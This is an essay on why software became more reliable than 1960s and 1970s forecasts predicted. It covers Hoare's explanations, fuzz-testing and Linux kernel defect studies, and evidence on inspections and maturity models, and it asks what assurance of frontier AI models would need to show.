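# What made software more reliable, and whether the same causes can work for frontier AI

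## The failure that was predicted and the explanations offered

Software reliability is the probability that a program runs without failure for a stated time under stated conditions of use. Lyu's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a handbook on the subject, takes much the same definition from the American National Standards Institute. In the late 1960s and the 1970s, several leading computer scientists expected poor reliability to severely limit what computers could be used for, because large programs would contain too many mistakes to depend on. But banks, telephone networks and aircraft came to run on programs far larger than those that had caused the alarm, with very little of the mathematical proof that the pessimists had thought necessary. The reasons are still disputed, and the question now has practical use because the companies that build the most capable AI models face a similar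 demand to give people grounds for trusting them.

### Defects and failures

A defect is a mistake in a program, whether or not it has ever caused trouble. A failure is an occasion when a system in use does not do what it should. Suppose a hotel's booking program has separate code for stays of more than 99 nights, and that code mistakenly subtracts the long-stay discount twice. Nobody has ever booked such a stay, so the defect has never caused a failure. Then the hotel starts renting rooms to building contractors for six months at a time, and the unchanged program sends out wrong bills.

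*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues that tried to settle the field's vocabulary, uses "fault" where others write "defect" or "bug", and calls a fault dormant as long as it causes no error. Unlike a valve or a bridge, software does not wear out. IEEE's *Software Reliability* explains that when software fails, a particular input or condition has triggered a fault that had been in the code since someone wrote it.

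Counting defects is therefore a poor way to measure reliability. Two programs with the same defect density (the number of defects per thousand lines of code) can differ widely in how often they fail, depending on where the defects are and how people use the program. A defect that an attacker can exploit is called a vulnerability. Attackers look for vulnerabilities in the code that ordinary customers never reach, so the hotel's program could serve its guests for years and still be easy to break into.

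### The software crisis

More than fifty people from eleven countries met at Garmisch, Germany, from 7 to 11 October 1968 for a conference sponsored by NATO's Science Committee. The planners had chosen the phrase "software engineering" to be provocative, because it implied that programmers lacked the theory and discipline of other engineers. *Software Engineering* (Naur and Randell, 1969), the edited report of the discussions, records that some members spoke of a "software crisis" or a "software gap". Two of them, David and Fraser, wrote that ambitions were getting further ahead of achievements, and they were alarmed by the "seemingly unavoidable fallibility of large software". Participants repeatedly cited OS/360, IBM's operating system for its new line of computers, which had taken at least 5,000 man-years of work and which one speaker called disappointing.

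Other members thought the gloom was overdone. Hastings, who worked among large installations running OS/360, found their users reasonably satisfied. Buxton said it was obvious that 99 per cent of computers worked tolerably well, and that the worry concerned the "sensitive edge". Kolence disliked the word "crisis", which he thought did not apply to payroll programs or sorting routines. Randell asked whether any of the good systems was good enough to trust with a human life from one second to the next. So people in 1968 were mostly alarmed about large, novel systems, especially those that controlled something dangerous.

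Later retellings made the crisis sound broader. Haigh (2010), in *Dijkstra's Crisis*, counted 28 contributors to Algol, a programming language designed by an international committee, among the 53 full participants at Garmisch, and found no manager responsible for a company's ordinary business programs. He says the phrase "software crisis" came into common use mainly after 1972, when Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist who had been at Garmisch, used it in his Turing Award lecture. Hellige (2006), in *Software Engineering Approaches*, argues more harshly that the organisers combined a greatly exaggerated description of the crisis with their own recipes for solving it. If he is right, part of the gap between the prediction and the outcome needs no explanation, because the prediction was inflated.

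Dijkstra's own case for worry was more than rhetoric, however. In *On the reliability of programs* he considered a program of N components, each of which has probability p of being right. The probability P that the whole program is right then satisfies

P ≤ p^N

With a thousand components, each 99 per cent likely to be right, the bound is about 0.00004. Raising p to 99.9 per cent raises the bound only to 0.37. He did not think testing could solve this problem. His university had a machine that multiplied numbers of 27 binary digits, which allows 2^54 different multiplications. At 2^14 a second, trying each once would take some 30,000 years. Tests could therefore reveal bugs but never prove that there were none. To be confident in a program, people had to look inside it, and programmers had to write programs whose structure let a person reason about all the cases together.

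Dijkstra (1972), in *The Humble Programmer*, called a convincing proof of correctness the only effective way to raise confidence in a program significantly. He predicted that well before the end of the 1970s, programmers who developed proof and program together would build the most demanding systems of the day virtually free of bugs, for a few per cent of the labour then required. On this view, large programs would stay unreliable unless the profession changed its methods, and for the most part it did not take up proof.

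The inequality is limited because P is the probability that a program contains no mistakes at all, and the hotel didn't need that. A program can be almost certain to contain defects and still run for years without a failure. Dijkstra's partial answer was that a programmer who writes a multiplication is thinking about any two numbers, and is entitled to do so only if the machine multiplies every pair correctly. That is a good reason to want correctness in the parts that everyone else builds on, but a much weaker basis for predicting how often a finished system will fail.

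### Hoare's question

Tony Hoare had better reason than most to take the forecast seriously. He had led the writing of an early Algol compiler in industry, and in 1969 he published a set of rules for proving programs correct, which he worked on for the rest of his academic career. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996), he asked why twenty years of pessimistic predictions had proved false. At the time, investigators had traced very few deaths to software errors, and telephone exchanges ran continuously on tens of millions of lines of code.

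His first explanation was management. Well-run projects held reviews at every transition, from planning to design to code to test results, where designers had to explain to colleagues why they believed their work was correct. If the reviewers were not satisfied, the designer redid the work, and managers learned of the delay immediately instead of at delivery.

Hoare accepted Dijkstra's logic about testing but thought it missed what tests are for. In a well-run factory, a test on a product is really a test of the methods that produced it, and a failed test sends the engineers back to the production line. If severe tests planned before the code is written find nothing wrong, that is strong evidence about the people and procedures behind the program. Hoare added that testers should prepare many more tests than they can run and choose among them at random at the last minute, so that programmers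 short of time cannot adapt the program to the tests and neglect the rest of its specification.

Two of Hoare's other answers were debugging, which removes the defects that users meet most often, and over-engineering, which adds spare capacity and redundant checks to keep the remaining defects from doing much damage. The last was research into programming itself. Theorists had persuaded programmers to give up jumps from one place in a program to another, to let the compiler check that each variable holds the right kind of value, and to hide the inner workings of one part of a program from the rest. Hoare says that before IBM gave up jumps, its senior managers needed assurance that the rule would do no harm. They got it from a theorem of Böhm and Jacopini, which shows that jumps are never strictly necessary. Proof had therefore influenced how people wrote programs, even though hardly anyone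 proved a program correct.

Hoare put the gap between research and practice at about twenty years. He did not regret it, because a company that adopts unfinished research fails if the research fails, and if the research keeps succeeding, competitors who waited benefit from the later improvements. He expected his own method to take longer. In *Retrospective*, Hoare (2009) recalls that when he began in 1968, he expected no widespread industrial use until after he retired, and that this had proved correct when he retired in 1999.

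Hoare's list rests on the judgment of programmers and managers at IBM, Digital and elsewhere, whom he thanks for their long experience, and he does not estimate how much each cause contributed. The computer scientist John Regehr, writing sixteen years later, would have put modularity first, by which he meant dividing a program so that most developers can ignore most of it. He also named security as the great weakness that had emerged since. Haldar, in *How did software get so reliable?*, adds that the lowest layers of software had been exercised in every imaginable way over two decades of use, and that programs had moved into data centres, where staff can fix problems before customers notice.

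Some did not accept the premise. Lyu wrote in the 1990s that the crises identified more than 25 years earlier were still the crises of the day. He and Hoare differ partly because Lyu's complaint includes cost and productivity, whereas Hoare was asking about programs already in service. Randell, who co-edited the Garmisch report, writes in *Fifty Years of Software Engineering* that packaged software, an industry that did not exist in 1968, has done very well, but that some large projects built for a single customer still have much the same problems as they did then.

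### Means and motives

Nearly everything on Hoare's list is something a software maker can do, but the list doesn't explain why a maker would pay for it. Process, tools and failure reports are means of preventing or finding defects. Liability, insurance, buyers and rivals give makers a motive to spend money on those means. Hoare mentioned motive only in passing, when he remarked that error rates fall dramatically in any industry once the cost of errors shifts from the customer back to whoever made them.

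Thirteen years later, Hoare recalled that people had long believed a fatal accident, perhaps followed by an expensive lawsuit, would drive software managers to consider proof, but this never happened. When a software error destroyed the Ariane 5 rocket on its maiden flight in 1996, the managers' first response was to test harder, and he thought a defendant who had followed the state of the art would always win in court. Managers changed their minds because of hackers, whose attacks shut down commerce around the world and cost an estimated $4 billion each time. The attacks exploited defects that no reasonable testing would have found, so companies had to turn to automatic analysis of the program's text. This analysis had become practical because faster computers and better algorithms had together improved the tools for proof about a trillion-fold, by his own crude multiplication.

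This is one man's recollection, but it shows why a full explanation may need both a means and a motive. The Ariane managers had a motive, and they responded with the method they already knew. Few companies had a reason to use Hoare's rules for proof for thirty years, although the rules provided a means.

There are six competing explanations. The first is process standards, which are written requirements for how an organisation makes software. This explanation builds on Hoare's first answer, and its best-known institutional champion is the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, which developed a five-level scale of discipline called the Capability Maturity Model. Hoare also supports a role for tools and safer languages, as does Regehr, who observed that static analysis, the automatic inspection of a program's text without running it, had become common, while full proofs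 had not entered mainstream practice at all. The argument from failure reports dates back to the Garmisch conference. According to Naur and Randell's report, Perlis wanted delivered systems to record data on their own performance, which would be sent back to the manufacturer. Haldar's point about old software is part of the same argument.

Hoare describes a general belief that liability is a motive for reliability, then rejects it. The security writer Bruce Schneier has argued for insurance, reasoning that an insurer who must pay for failures will charge careless firms more. The last explanation is market pressure, though its supporters favor different kinds of market. Lyu describes how a company that sells millions of identical copies fears a single bug that could force a recall and wipe out the product's profits, which suggests that large sellers have the strongest reason to be careful.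 At Garmisch, most of those who stayed for a late session on pricing wanted manufacturers to charge for software separately from hardware, and one argument for this was that more competition would raise quality. Buxton held that money was the best feedback about a bad system, but Galler replied that the typical user could not reject a major system from a large manufacturer.

### Frontier models and what assurance would have to show

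A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Users give it a question or task in ordinary language, and it produces text, program code or a series of actions on a computer. It consists of a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, and a comparatively short program that does arithmetic with them. Engineers write the program but not the parameters, which are set through training. A training program gives the model a passage of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. In later rounds, it adjusts the parameters to favour answers that human raters or automatic checks have scored highly.

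When the hotel's programmer hears of the wrong bill, she can find the line that subtracts the discount twice, correct it and see exactly what she has changed. A developer whose model gives a dangerous answer usually can't find such a line. The common remedies are to place separate filters around the model and to train it further, which changes many of its numbers at once and may change its behaviour in other situations. The word "defect" therefore fits a model only loosely, and "failure" fits better, provided that someone has said what the model should do.

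Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a system's safety or reliability. Avižienis and colleagues define a dependable system as one that avoids failures more frequent or more severe than is acceptable, and they require a specification to state those limits for a given environment of use. The developer of a frontier model would therefore have to say which uses a claim of dependability covers, which behaviour is unacceptable, and how rare that behaviour must be. Evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it behaves, would supply part of the evidence. The developer would also need reasons to believe that the results hold outside the test, including when users try to provoke a failure, and that they will still hold after the next round of training. A safety case is a structured argument that ties such claims to their evidence for a stated use.

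The first of these demands has always applied, at least in part, to ordinary software. Hoare conceded that verification protects only against errors that someone has specified accurately, not against mistakes in the specification itself. His defence of testing is also harder to apply to AI models, because it depends on builders not fitting the product to the tests, and training fits a model to whatever its developers score.

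## How much more reliable software became

Hoare took it as given that software had become reliable, and asked why. No single number shows how much more reliable it became. People measure the improvement by defect density, failures per hour of use, vulnerabilities or deaths, and one of these can rise while another falls.

### Four measures that can disagree

Hoare cited crude estimates that professionally written programs reach the customer with between one and ten errors per thousand lines of code. Suppose a program has 10 million lines and 5 defects per thousand, or 50,000 defects in total. If it later grows to 100 million lines while its defect density falls by four-fifths, to 1 per thousand, the total doubles to 100,000.

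Neither figure gives the failure rate, which depends on how often people trigger each defect. If use triggers defect number i at a rate of r_i times an hour, the program's failure rate λ is roughly the sum over all n defects:

λ = r_1 + r_2 + … + r_n

Suppose that ten of the 50,000 defects in the smaller program each cause a failure once in 100 hours, and that each of the others causes one once in 10 million hours. The ten add up to 0.1 failures an hour and the other 49,990 to only 0.005, so the program fails about every nine and a half hours. If failures come at random at a steady rate λ, the chance of running for t hours without one is e^(−λt), which is 43 per cent for an eight-hour day. Once programmers repair the ten, the chance rises to 96 per cent, although the defect density has hardly changed.

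Hoare compared defects to mosquitoes. People can swat the ones that bite immediately and live comfortably with the ones that hardly ever bite.

Total failures also depend on how much people use software. If the failure rate per hour falls tenfold while hours of use grow a hundredfold, there are ten times as many failures. Counts of vulnerabilities also rise when more people search for them, or search with better tools, even if the programs stay the same.

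Defect density also misses failures that don't start in the code. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) attributes only a tiny proportion of failures to coding mistakes. It says most problems arise when developers misunderstand or wrongly record what a system has to do, and the next largest group comes from designs that don't suit the people operating them. Vulnerabilities are the exception, since the overwhelming majority are in the code. Defect density should therefore be a better guide to security than to everyday failures.

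### Counting deaths

Hoare reported that Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist of technology, had analyzed several thousand deaths attributed to dependence on computers. Software errors explained "only ten or so" of them, and most of those came from a couple of cases in which cancer patients received wrong doses of radiation.

The figure is sensitive to definitions. MacKenzie (1994), in *Computer-related accidental death*, set out to explore what a survey of fatal accidents involving computers should include, and began by defining "death", "accidental", "computer" and "related" one by one. He kept software errors apart from physical causes and from trouble in the interaction between people and computers. Three cases that the National Research Council describes show how much depends on where the counter draws these lines:

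- In February 1991 an Iraqi missile killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Government investigators found that a software error had kept a Patriot battery from intercepting it. This one event exceeds Hoare's total, but only if the counter includes people killed by an enemy weapon that a defence failed to stop.
- In Afghanistan, a soldier entered the coordinates of a target into a satellite positioning device, changed its battery and pressed "Fire". The device had reset the coordinates to its own position, as its designers intended, and the strike reportedly killed three soldiers. A strict counter would find no coding error here.
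- An airliner crash in Guam in 1997 killed 200 people. A correctly configured altitude warning system would almost certainly have prevented it, but a wrong setting is not obviously a software error.

Many cases are also never counted. The committee cites a 1986 study in which US government auditors examined more than 1,000 medical device failures and found that hospitals and manufacturers had reported only 1 per cent of them to the regulator. Between 1992 and 1998, the regulator traced 242 of 3,140 device recalls to faulty software, and 192 of those to defects that programmers introduced while maintaining the software.

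Hoare's "ten or so" is therefore too low as a general total, although coding errors may still cause only a small share of computer-related deaths. Even a firm count would measure the safety of whole systems, including the mechanical safeguards and human operators around the program. One heading in MacKenzie's conclusions is "Self-negating prophecies", meaning warnings that prevent what they predict. If fear of software led engineers to keep it out of the most dangerous jobs, or to add other safeguards around it, the death toll would stay low even if the code did not improve.

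### Thirty years of random input

A series of experiments at the University of Wisconsin measured failures directly. They began when a researcher was working from home over a telephone line during a storm. Noise on the line added stray characters to his commands, and he was surprised that these crashed basic programs.

Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, turned the accident into a test method, which they called fuzz. One program produced random characters, a second passed them to programs that expected a person at a keyboard, and a set of scripts recorded what happened. The inputs were up to 100,000 bytes long, some with only printable characters and others with control characters and zero bytes as well. The researchers counted a program as failing if it crashed or appeared to loop forever, and did not check whether its output was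 correct. They tested 88 utilities, the small programs that come with Unix for jobs such as editing, sorting and compiling. Between 25 and 33 per cent of the utilities failed on each version of Unix that they tested fully.

The group published these results in 1990 and repeated the tests three times. The table gives the share of utilities that failed on the main systems.

| System | 1990 | 1995 | 2006 | 2020 |
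|---|---|---|---|---|
| SunOS | 29% | 23% | | |
| HP-UX | 33% | 18% | | |
| AIX | 24% | 20% | | |
| Linux | | 9% | | 12% |
| macOS | | | 7% | 16% |
| FreeBSD | | | | 19% |

In *Fuzz Revisited*, Miller, Koski and colleagues (1995) found that all three commercial systems they had tested before had improved. But about 40 per cent of the bugs they had reported in 1990 remained in exactly the same form, even though they had given away their tools and listed the faulty lines. They could not crash any of the network services they tried, but 22 of 38 graphical applications failed, and 10 of the 38 failed on random but legal mouse and keyboard events. They suspected that basic utilities were neglected because they bring a company little glory, whereas network services had received more attention.

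The 2020 results were worse than the group expected. Miller, Zhang and Heymann (2020), in *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*, used simple random input, without the feedback that steers modern fuzzing tools deeper into a program. Nine of 74 utilities failed on Linux, 12 of 76 on macOS and 15 of 78 on FreeBSD, a free version of Unix. The group writes in *Classic Fuzz Testing* (2025), a teaching chapter, that it does not understand why the results for Linux and macOS got worse.

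The programs may not have got much worse, because the tests changed too. The earlier studies never used an input larger than 100 kilobytes, whereas the largest files in 2020 were about a thousand times that size. Three of the nine Linux failures needed inputs of more than 100 kilobytes. Without them the Linux failure rate is 8 per cent, slightly below that of 1995. The new scripts also gave programs random files named on the command line, which the old ones had not. The list of programs tested changed as well, growing from 55 to 74 on Linux and shrinking from 135 to 76 on macOS. In any case, the difference between five failures among 55 Linux programs and nine among 74 could be due to chance. The rise on macOS is harder to dismiss, because the failure rate there stays above 10 per cent even without the failures that needed large inputs.

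A rerun of the original inputs suggests the opposite. The security company Trail of Bits, in *Fuzzing Like It's 1989* (2018), fed the old random files to 81 utilities on newer versions of Linux. The failure rate fell from 9 per cent in 1995 to 5 per cent on a 2014 release, 4 per cent on a 2016 release and 2 per cent on Ubuntu 18.04, from 2018. Miller and colleagues found a failure rate of 12 per cent on that same Ubuntu release. The old files had been public for more than twenty years, so maintainers could have repaired just the defects those files exposed. Hoare's advice to choose tests at random at the last minute was meant to prevent this. Some of the improvement is probably real, but the 2 per cent figure likely understates how often Linux utilities fail on random input.

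Miller and colleagues also tested 14 utilities that volunteers had rewritten in Rust, a newer language designed to prevent improper memory access. None of the Rust versions crashed, but three hung, compared with one of the 14 standard versions. Two of the three were slow rather than stuck. Given a single line of 93 million characters, the indexing program ptx had done 22 per cent of the work after 34 hours and would have needed about 155 hours in total. Memory safety does not make a slow algorithm faster. Miller and colleagues thought 14 simple programs were too few for a sweeping comparison.

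They traced each failure to its cause. Mistakes with pointers and arrays, in which a program runs past the end of the memory set aside for its data, were still common after thirty years. Several older kinds of mistake had disappeared, including division by zero and the use of input functions known to be dangerous. Some of the defects dated from 1994, but a tally by year of discovery would list them under 2020. Rising totals of reported vulnerabilities can mislead in the same way, because they may include old defects that were only recently found.

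These crash rates come closer to measuring how a program copes with accidents, and with attackers who can choose its input, than how reliable it is in normal use. Hardly anyone gives a debugger nine megabytes of random data, so a rate of 12 per cent doesn't mean that one Linux utility in eight fails in ordinary work.

### The Linux kernel

Palix, Thomas and colleagues counted defects instead of failures in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which manages the hardware for every other program. Their paper *Faults in Linux 2.6* (2014) expands their 2011 paper *Faults in Linux*. They used static analysis to look for a dozen kinds of mistake, such as using memory after giving it up, or taking a lock and never releasing it. They inspected by hand all 5,169 separate reports that their tool produced for versions released between December 2003 and July 2011, and judged 3,146 to be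 real defects.

Over those years the kernel grew by 160 per cent, while the number of these defects rose by only 12.5 per cent. Defects per line therefore fell by 57 per cent, to fewer than 90 per million lines. This rate is far below Hoare's range of one to ten per thousand lines because the tool looked for only a dozen kinds of mistake, so the fall in the rate is more informative than the rate itself.

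Earlier versions had shown the reverse trend. In the 2001 study that Palix and colleagues set out to repeat, Chou and colleagues found that the kernel grew 17-fold between version 1.0 (released in 1994) and version 2.4.1 (2001), while the number of defects of the kinds they looked for grew 33-fold, so defect density roughly doubled. The two studies' counts can't be combined into a single trend because Chou's original checking rules were never published. On version 2.4.1, Chou's tool reported 1,025 defects and Palix's found 569.

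After 2003, programmers introduced these mistakes at a growing rate, but in many versions they removed more than they added. A typical defect survived for about two years. Programmers were regularly using several automatic checking tools by then, but Palix and colleagues concluded that the tools had only a small effect on the kinds of defect the study counted.

These records of the kernel and the utilities are consistent. A utility fails the Wisconsin test if random input reaches a single defect, however many others its maintainers have repaired. The kernel also gets far more scrutiny than a program for underlining text. The evidence supports a large improvement in some heavily used and closely watched software, and little or none in some neglected programs.

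### What would show that a cause worked

The National Research Council's committee complained in 2007 of a "pervasive lack of evidence" about how often and how badly software fails, how dependable existing systems are, which development methods work, and whether certification helps. It therefore mostly avoided endorsing particular methods. It still thought that the excellent record of aircraft software was probably due in large part to a culture of meticulous attention to detail. That may be right, but it is an expert judgement based on little data.

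Three tests make it easier to judge whether something made software more reliable. The improvement should have begun after the supposed cause, with a plausible delay. Similar software that the cause did not reach should have improved less. Other possible causes should have stayed the same, or the researcher should have accounted for them.

The Wisconsin results show how hard it is to pass all three. Commercial Unix became more reliable in the five years after Miller and colleagues published their list of bugs, so the timing fits. But every vendor could read the list, so there is no comparison group, and the bugs that survived suggest that many vendors ignored it. In a 1995 comparison of free and commercial software, the failure rate was 6 per cent for the GNU utilities and 9 per cent for Linux, against an average of 23 per cent for the commercial systems. Any of several rival causes could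 account for this gap. Miller and colleagues noted that the free projects had skilled volunteers, users who could read and repair the code, and named people who answered bug reports, while the companies had to support more customers and more kinds of machine.

Changes within the Linux kernel offer a better test. Chou and colleagues had reported that drivers, the parts that operate particular devices, had certain defects at up to seven times the rate of the rest of the kernel. Many researchers then worked on making drivers more reliable, and from version 2.6.19 onwards their defect rate was about average. The rest of the kernel serves as a comparison group with the same language and release schedule, which rules out many other explanations. Palix and colleagues credit the attention that drivers received. Regression to the mean could also explain the improvement, because researchers singled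 out drivers for their extreme defect rate, and extreme rates tend to move back towards the average even if nobody intervenes.

Nobody has randomly assigned software companies to standards, languages or insurers, so evidence about the larger causes will usually be weaker than this. Still, if failures fell sharply soon after a change, and only in the products it affected, that would be much harder to attribute to other causes than a slow improvement across the whole industry.

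## The case for process standards

Supporters of process standards think most defects come from undisciplined work. For example, someone starts coding before anyone has agreed what the program should do, nobody checks the design, or two people change the same file without telling each other. If they are right, managers can prevent defects by controlling how the work is done, and a buyer can judge a supplier by having an assessor examine its processes. The idea came from factories, where quality experts had long taught that better processes yield better products. Watts Humphrey applied it to software at the Software Engineering Institute, which the US Department of Defense had founded. *Characterizing the Software Process* (Humphrey, 1987) set out the framework that grew into the Capability Maturity Model.

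### How an inspection runs

Michael Fagan began his career in hardware, where a mistake in silicon means scrapping the parts. He moved to software development at IBM in 1971. In *A History of Software Inspections*, Fagan (2002) recalls that people signed off requirements because the deadline had arrived, and rarely because they understood them. By various estimates, repairing defects took 30 to 80 per cent of all development work. Fagan thought repairs cost 10 to 100 times less when programmers made them early, so he looked for a way to find defects before testing began.

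*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes an inspection team that usually has four members: the designer, the coder, a tester, and a moderator who preferably comes from an unrelated project. After an overview, each member studies the documents alone, using a list of the errors that recent inspections found most often. In the meeting that follows, a reader, usually the coder, paraphrases the design aloud, covering every piece of logic and taking every branch at least once, while the others ask questions. When a question exposes an error, the moderator records its type and severity and the reader continues. The team doesn't look for solutions in the meeting, because Fagan found that teams work best with one objective at a time. The meeting stops after two hours, because people then start to miss errors.

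The moderator writes a report within a day, the designer or coder corrects the errors, and the moderator checks every correction. If more than 5 per cent of the material has changed, the team inspects all of it again. Systems programmers inspected about 150 lines of code an hour.

In a trial on part of an IBM operating system, later testing found 38 per cent fewer errors per thousand lines in inspected code than in code reviewed only in less formal walk-throughs. At the insurer Aetna, two programmers wrote a program of 4,439 statements. Inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements, unit tests and preparation for the acceptance test found another 8, and the acceptance test and six months of use found none, so the inspections caught 82 per cent of the known errors. The work took 46.5 programmer-days, including the inspection meetings, against a forecast of 62.

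These were Fagan's own showcase results, but most later studies also found that reviews work. *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (Boehm and Basili, 2001) reports that peer reviews caught between 31 and 93 per cent of defects, with a median of about 60. Inspections have the most direct evidence of any part of the case for process, because a written record shows which defects the team found and when.

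Inspections benefit a project within months, but organisations were slow to adopt them. Fagan needed three and a half years of trials before he published, and in 2001, thirty years after he began, he complained that many organisations still did not hold them. Inspections take 20 to 30 per cent of the effort in the first half of a project, and managers feared that this would delay delivery.

### The five levels

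An inspection controls one step. The Capability Maturity Model covers the whole organisation, and its best-known edition is the one that Paulk, Curtis and colleagues (1993), in *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1*, produced for the Software Engineering Institute. Assessors place an organisation on one of five levels:

- **Level 1, initial.** People work ad hoc. Procedures may exist, but not everyone follows them.
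- **Level 2, repeatable.** Projects follow the same basic procedures each time, with little training and few written standards.
- **Level 3, defined.** The organisation writes its standards down, trains everyone in them and holds peer reviews.
- **Level 4, managed.** Projects measure their work and their products, and act when a measurement leaves its normal range.
- **Level 5, optimizing.** Staff trace defects back to their causes and change the process so that the same defects do not recur.

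Motorola's Government Electronics Division shows what level 4 means in practice. *How Software Process Improvement Helped Motorola* (Diaz and Sligo, 1997) explains that each project estimated how many problems its engineers had introduced in a phase such as detailed design, and what share they had caught before the next phase began. If reviews caught 75 problems out of 100, the project was below the division's lower limit of 85 per cent, so the team had to find out why its reviews were missing so many.

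This discipline should also work best on the worst defects, because reviews of requirements and designs can catch them. According to the software consultant Capers Jones, the most severe errors generally begin in the requirements and the next most severe in the design, while coding and documentation produce most of the minor ones.

### What happened to severe defects

*Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?* (Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter, 2012) tested this prediction on an inventory system of 7.7 million lines. One large company built the system for one customer over twenty years, rising from level 1 to level 5 in that time. The study used records of 7,545 defects, 6,190 found before the customer accepted the software and 1,355 found in use. A defect counted as severe if it crashed the system or stopped an important function from working, and both the company and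 the customer reviewed these ratings.

They then fitted a statistical model that estimates the chance that a defect is severe, allowing for the project's size and complexity and the clarity of its requirements. The table gives some of their estimates.

| Estimated share of defects that are severe | Level 1 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Found in use, average project | 80% | 26% |
| Found in use, clear requirements | 78% | 24% |
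| Found in use, unclear requirements | 82% | 29% |
| Found in development, average project | 64% | 53% |
| Found in development, clear requirements | 64% | 47% |
| Found in development, unclear requirements | 63% | 59% |
| Found in development, large project | 69% | 44% |
| Found in development, small project | 58% | 61% |

For defects found in development, the benefit shrank from 17 percentage points to 4 where the requirements were unclear. A disciplined team can check that a program matches its requirements, but that helps less when nobody is sure what the requirements mean. For defects found in use, the clarity of the requirements made no significant difference.

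The result for defects found in use is also more robust than the result for development defects. Among development defects, maturity level and severity had almost no correlation (−0.009) before the researchers adjusted for other factors, so that finding depends heavily on their model. Among defects found in use, the raw data already showed a modest correlation (−0.15).

The study covers thousands of defects, but it is smaller than that number suggests because the company changed maturity level only a few times. The company took twelve years to climb from level 1 to level 3, fell back to level 2 in the thirteenth, recovered in the fourteenth and ended at level 5. Anything else that improved over those two decades could be mistaken for an effect of maturity. Harter and colleagues ruled out several other explanations: the programming language stayed the same, nobody reused code, and team experience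 and turnover made no significant difference. They do not report checking whether better testing tools played a part.

The share of severe defects could also fall without their number falling, if testers logged more cosmetic faults. Earlier work did examine the number of defects. *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort* (Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter, 2000) studied 30 products from a major firm and found higher quality at higher levels of process maturity. The extra process took effort, but having fewer defects saved more, so projects took less time and labour overall. *The Life Cycle Effects of Software Process Improvement* (Harter, Slaughter and Krishnan, 1998), a first report on this research, found that each improvement raised quality by less than the one before. The firm's systems integration division worked on a system for planning materials from 1984 to 1996.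 It is probably the same company as in the 2012 study, in which case all three papers describe the same success.

The trend was steeper at Motorola, where projects at level 2 had 890 defects per million assembly-equivalent lines of code. The figures for levels 3, 4 and 5 were 411, 205 and 126, so defects roughly halved with each level. Diaz and Sligo calculated that a typical project spent $90,180 on process improvement and saved $611,200 in repairs.

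But the projects rated themselves, most were unfinished, and each level had only five to nine projects. Motorola was also running separate company-wide drives for quality and speed, and Diaz and Sligo say that maturity was not the only cause of the gains. They counted as "defects" problems that had slipped from one phase of development into a later one, so their counts are weak evidence about failures after delivery. Projects at level 3 were also slower and less productive than those at level 2, apparently because staff had to learn many new procedures at once.

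At Hewlett-Packard, by contrast, severe defects fell less than defects overall. The company aimed to cut the density of defects found after release tenfold in five years, and critical and serious defects by the same factor. Harter and colleagues report that after nine years, defect density had fallen 6-fold, but critical and serious defects had fallen only 2.5-fold. If a program of fixed size had started with 600 defects, 60 of them severe, it would have ended with 100, 24 of them severe. The severe share would have risen from 10 to 24 per cent.

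That matters because about 0.3 per cent of the defects in nine large IBM products caused about 90 per cent of the downtime, according to an analysis that Boehm and Basili cite. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to Hewlett-Packard, because its goal for severe defects was a total count and its overall goal was a density. If its programs grew during those nine years, severe defects per line fell by more than a factor of 2.5. Even so, the improvement was much slower than the company had planned, and it does not support the idea that process removes the worst defects first.

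This kind of process improvement has a long time lag. Humphrey published his framework in 1987. Motorola's division was at level 2 in 1989, reached level 3 in 1992 and level 4 in 1995, and published its defect figures in 1997, ten years after the framework. The company Harter studied took twelve years to rise two levels.

### Who reports success, and who buys a score

All of these firms chose to improve, and they or their researchers chose to publish. *Empirical Studies of Software Process Assessment Methods* (Goldenson, El Emam and colleagues, 1996) explains why published cases are nearly always successes. A company that tried and failed doesn't want to advertise it. It probably has no figures either, because organisations usually start collecting reliable defect data only once they have become fairly disciplined.

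They reduced the bias towards success stories by surveying a broad range of organisations one to three years after an assessment. They received answers from 138 people in 56 organisations. Nearly a quarter of those at maturity level 1 called their products only fair or poor, whereas everyone at level 3 called theirs good or excellent. However, the respondents were grading their own employers and knew their employers' maturity levels. Two of the four researchers worked for the Software Engineering Institute, which had created the scale.

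By the mid-1990s the US Navy and Air Force were using assessment scores when they awarded contracts. This gave suppliers a motive to improve, and Motorola's division met most of the criteria for level 2 just by doing what its government contracts required. But suppliers also had a motive to obtain the score as cheaply as possible, which may make it a less reliable measure of their work.

Something like this happened with the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying software security that some government agencies require. The National Research Council reported in 2007 that a company usually hires a contractor to write whatever documents and tests the evaluators need, and a second team of contractors, sometimes from the same firm, reads them. The company can often exclude troublesome features from the version under evaluation.

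Certified products had no fewer vulnerabilities than uncertified ones, and sometimes had more. Microsoft spent many millions of dollars certifying Windows 2000, and the certification wasn't finished until about three years after the product's release. For its successor, Windows Server 2003, Microsoft added steps such as static analysis to its development process. Windows Server 2003 had about half the rate of critical vulnerabilities even before it was certified. The change in how programmers worked therefore seems to have helped, although the certificate did not reflect it.

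### How aviation ties evidence to danger

Aircraft makers use a standard, DO-178, that regulates evidence in more detail. Airliners began to carry software in the 1970s, and in 1980 manufacturers, airlines, academics and certifiers formed a committee to decide how to evaluate it. The committee issued the first version of DO-178 in 1982. The 1992 revision, DO-178B, became the worldwide standard in practice, and DO-178C added supplements on newer methods in 2012.

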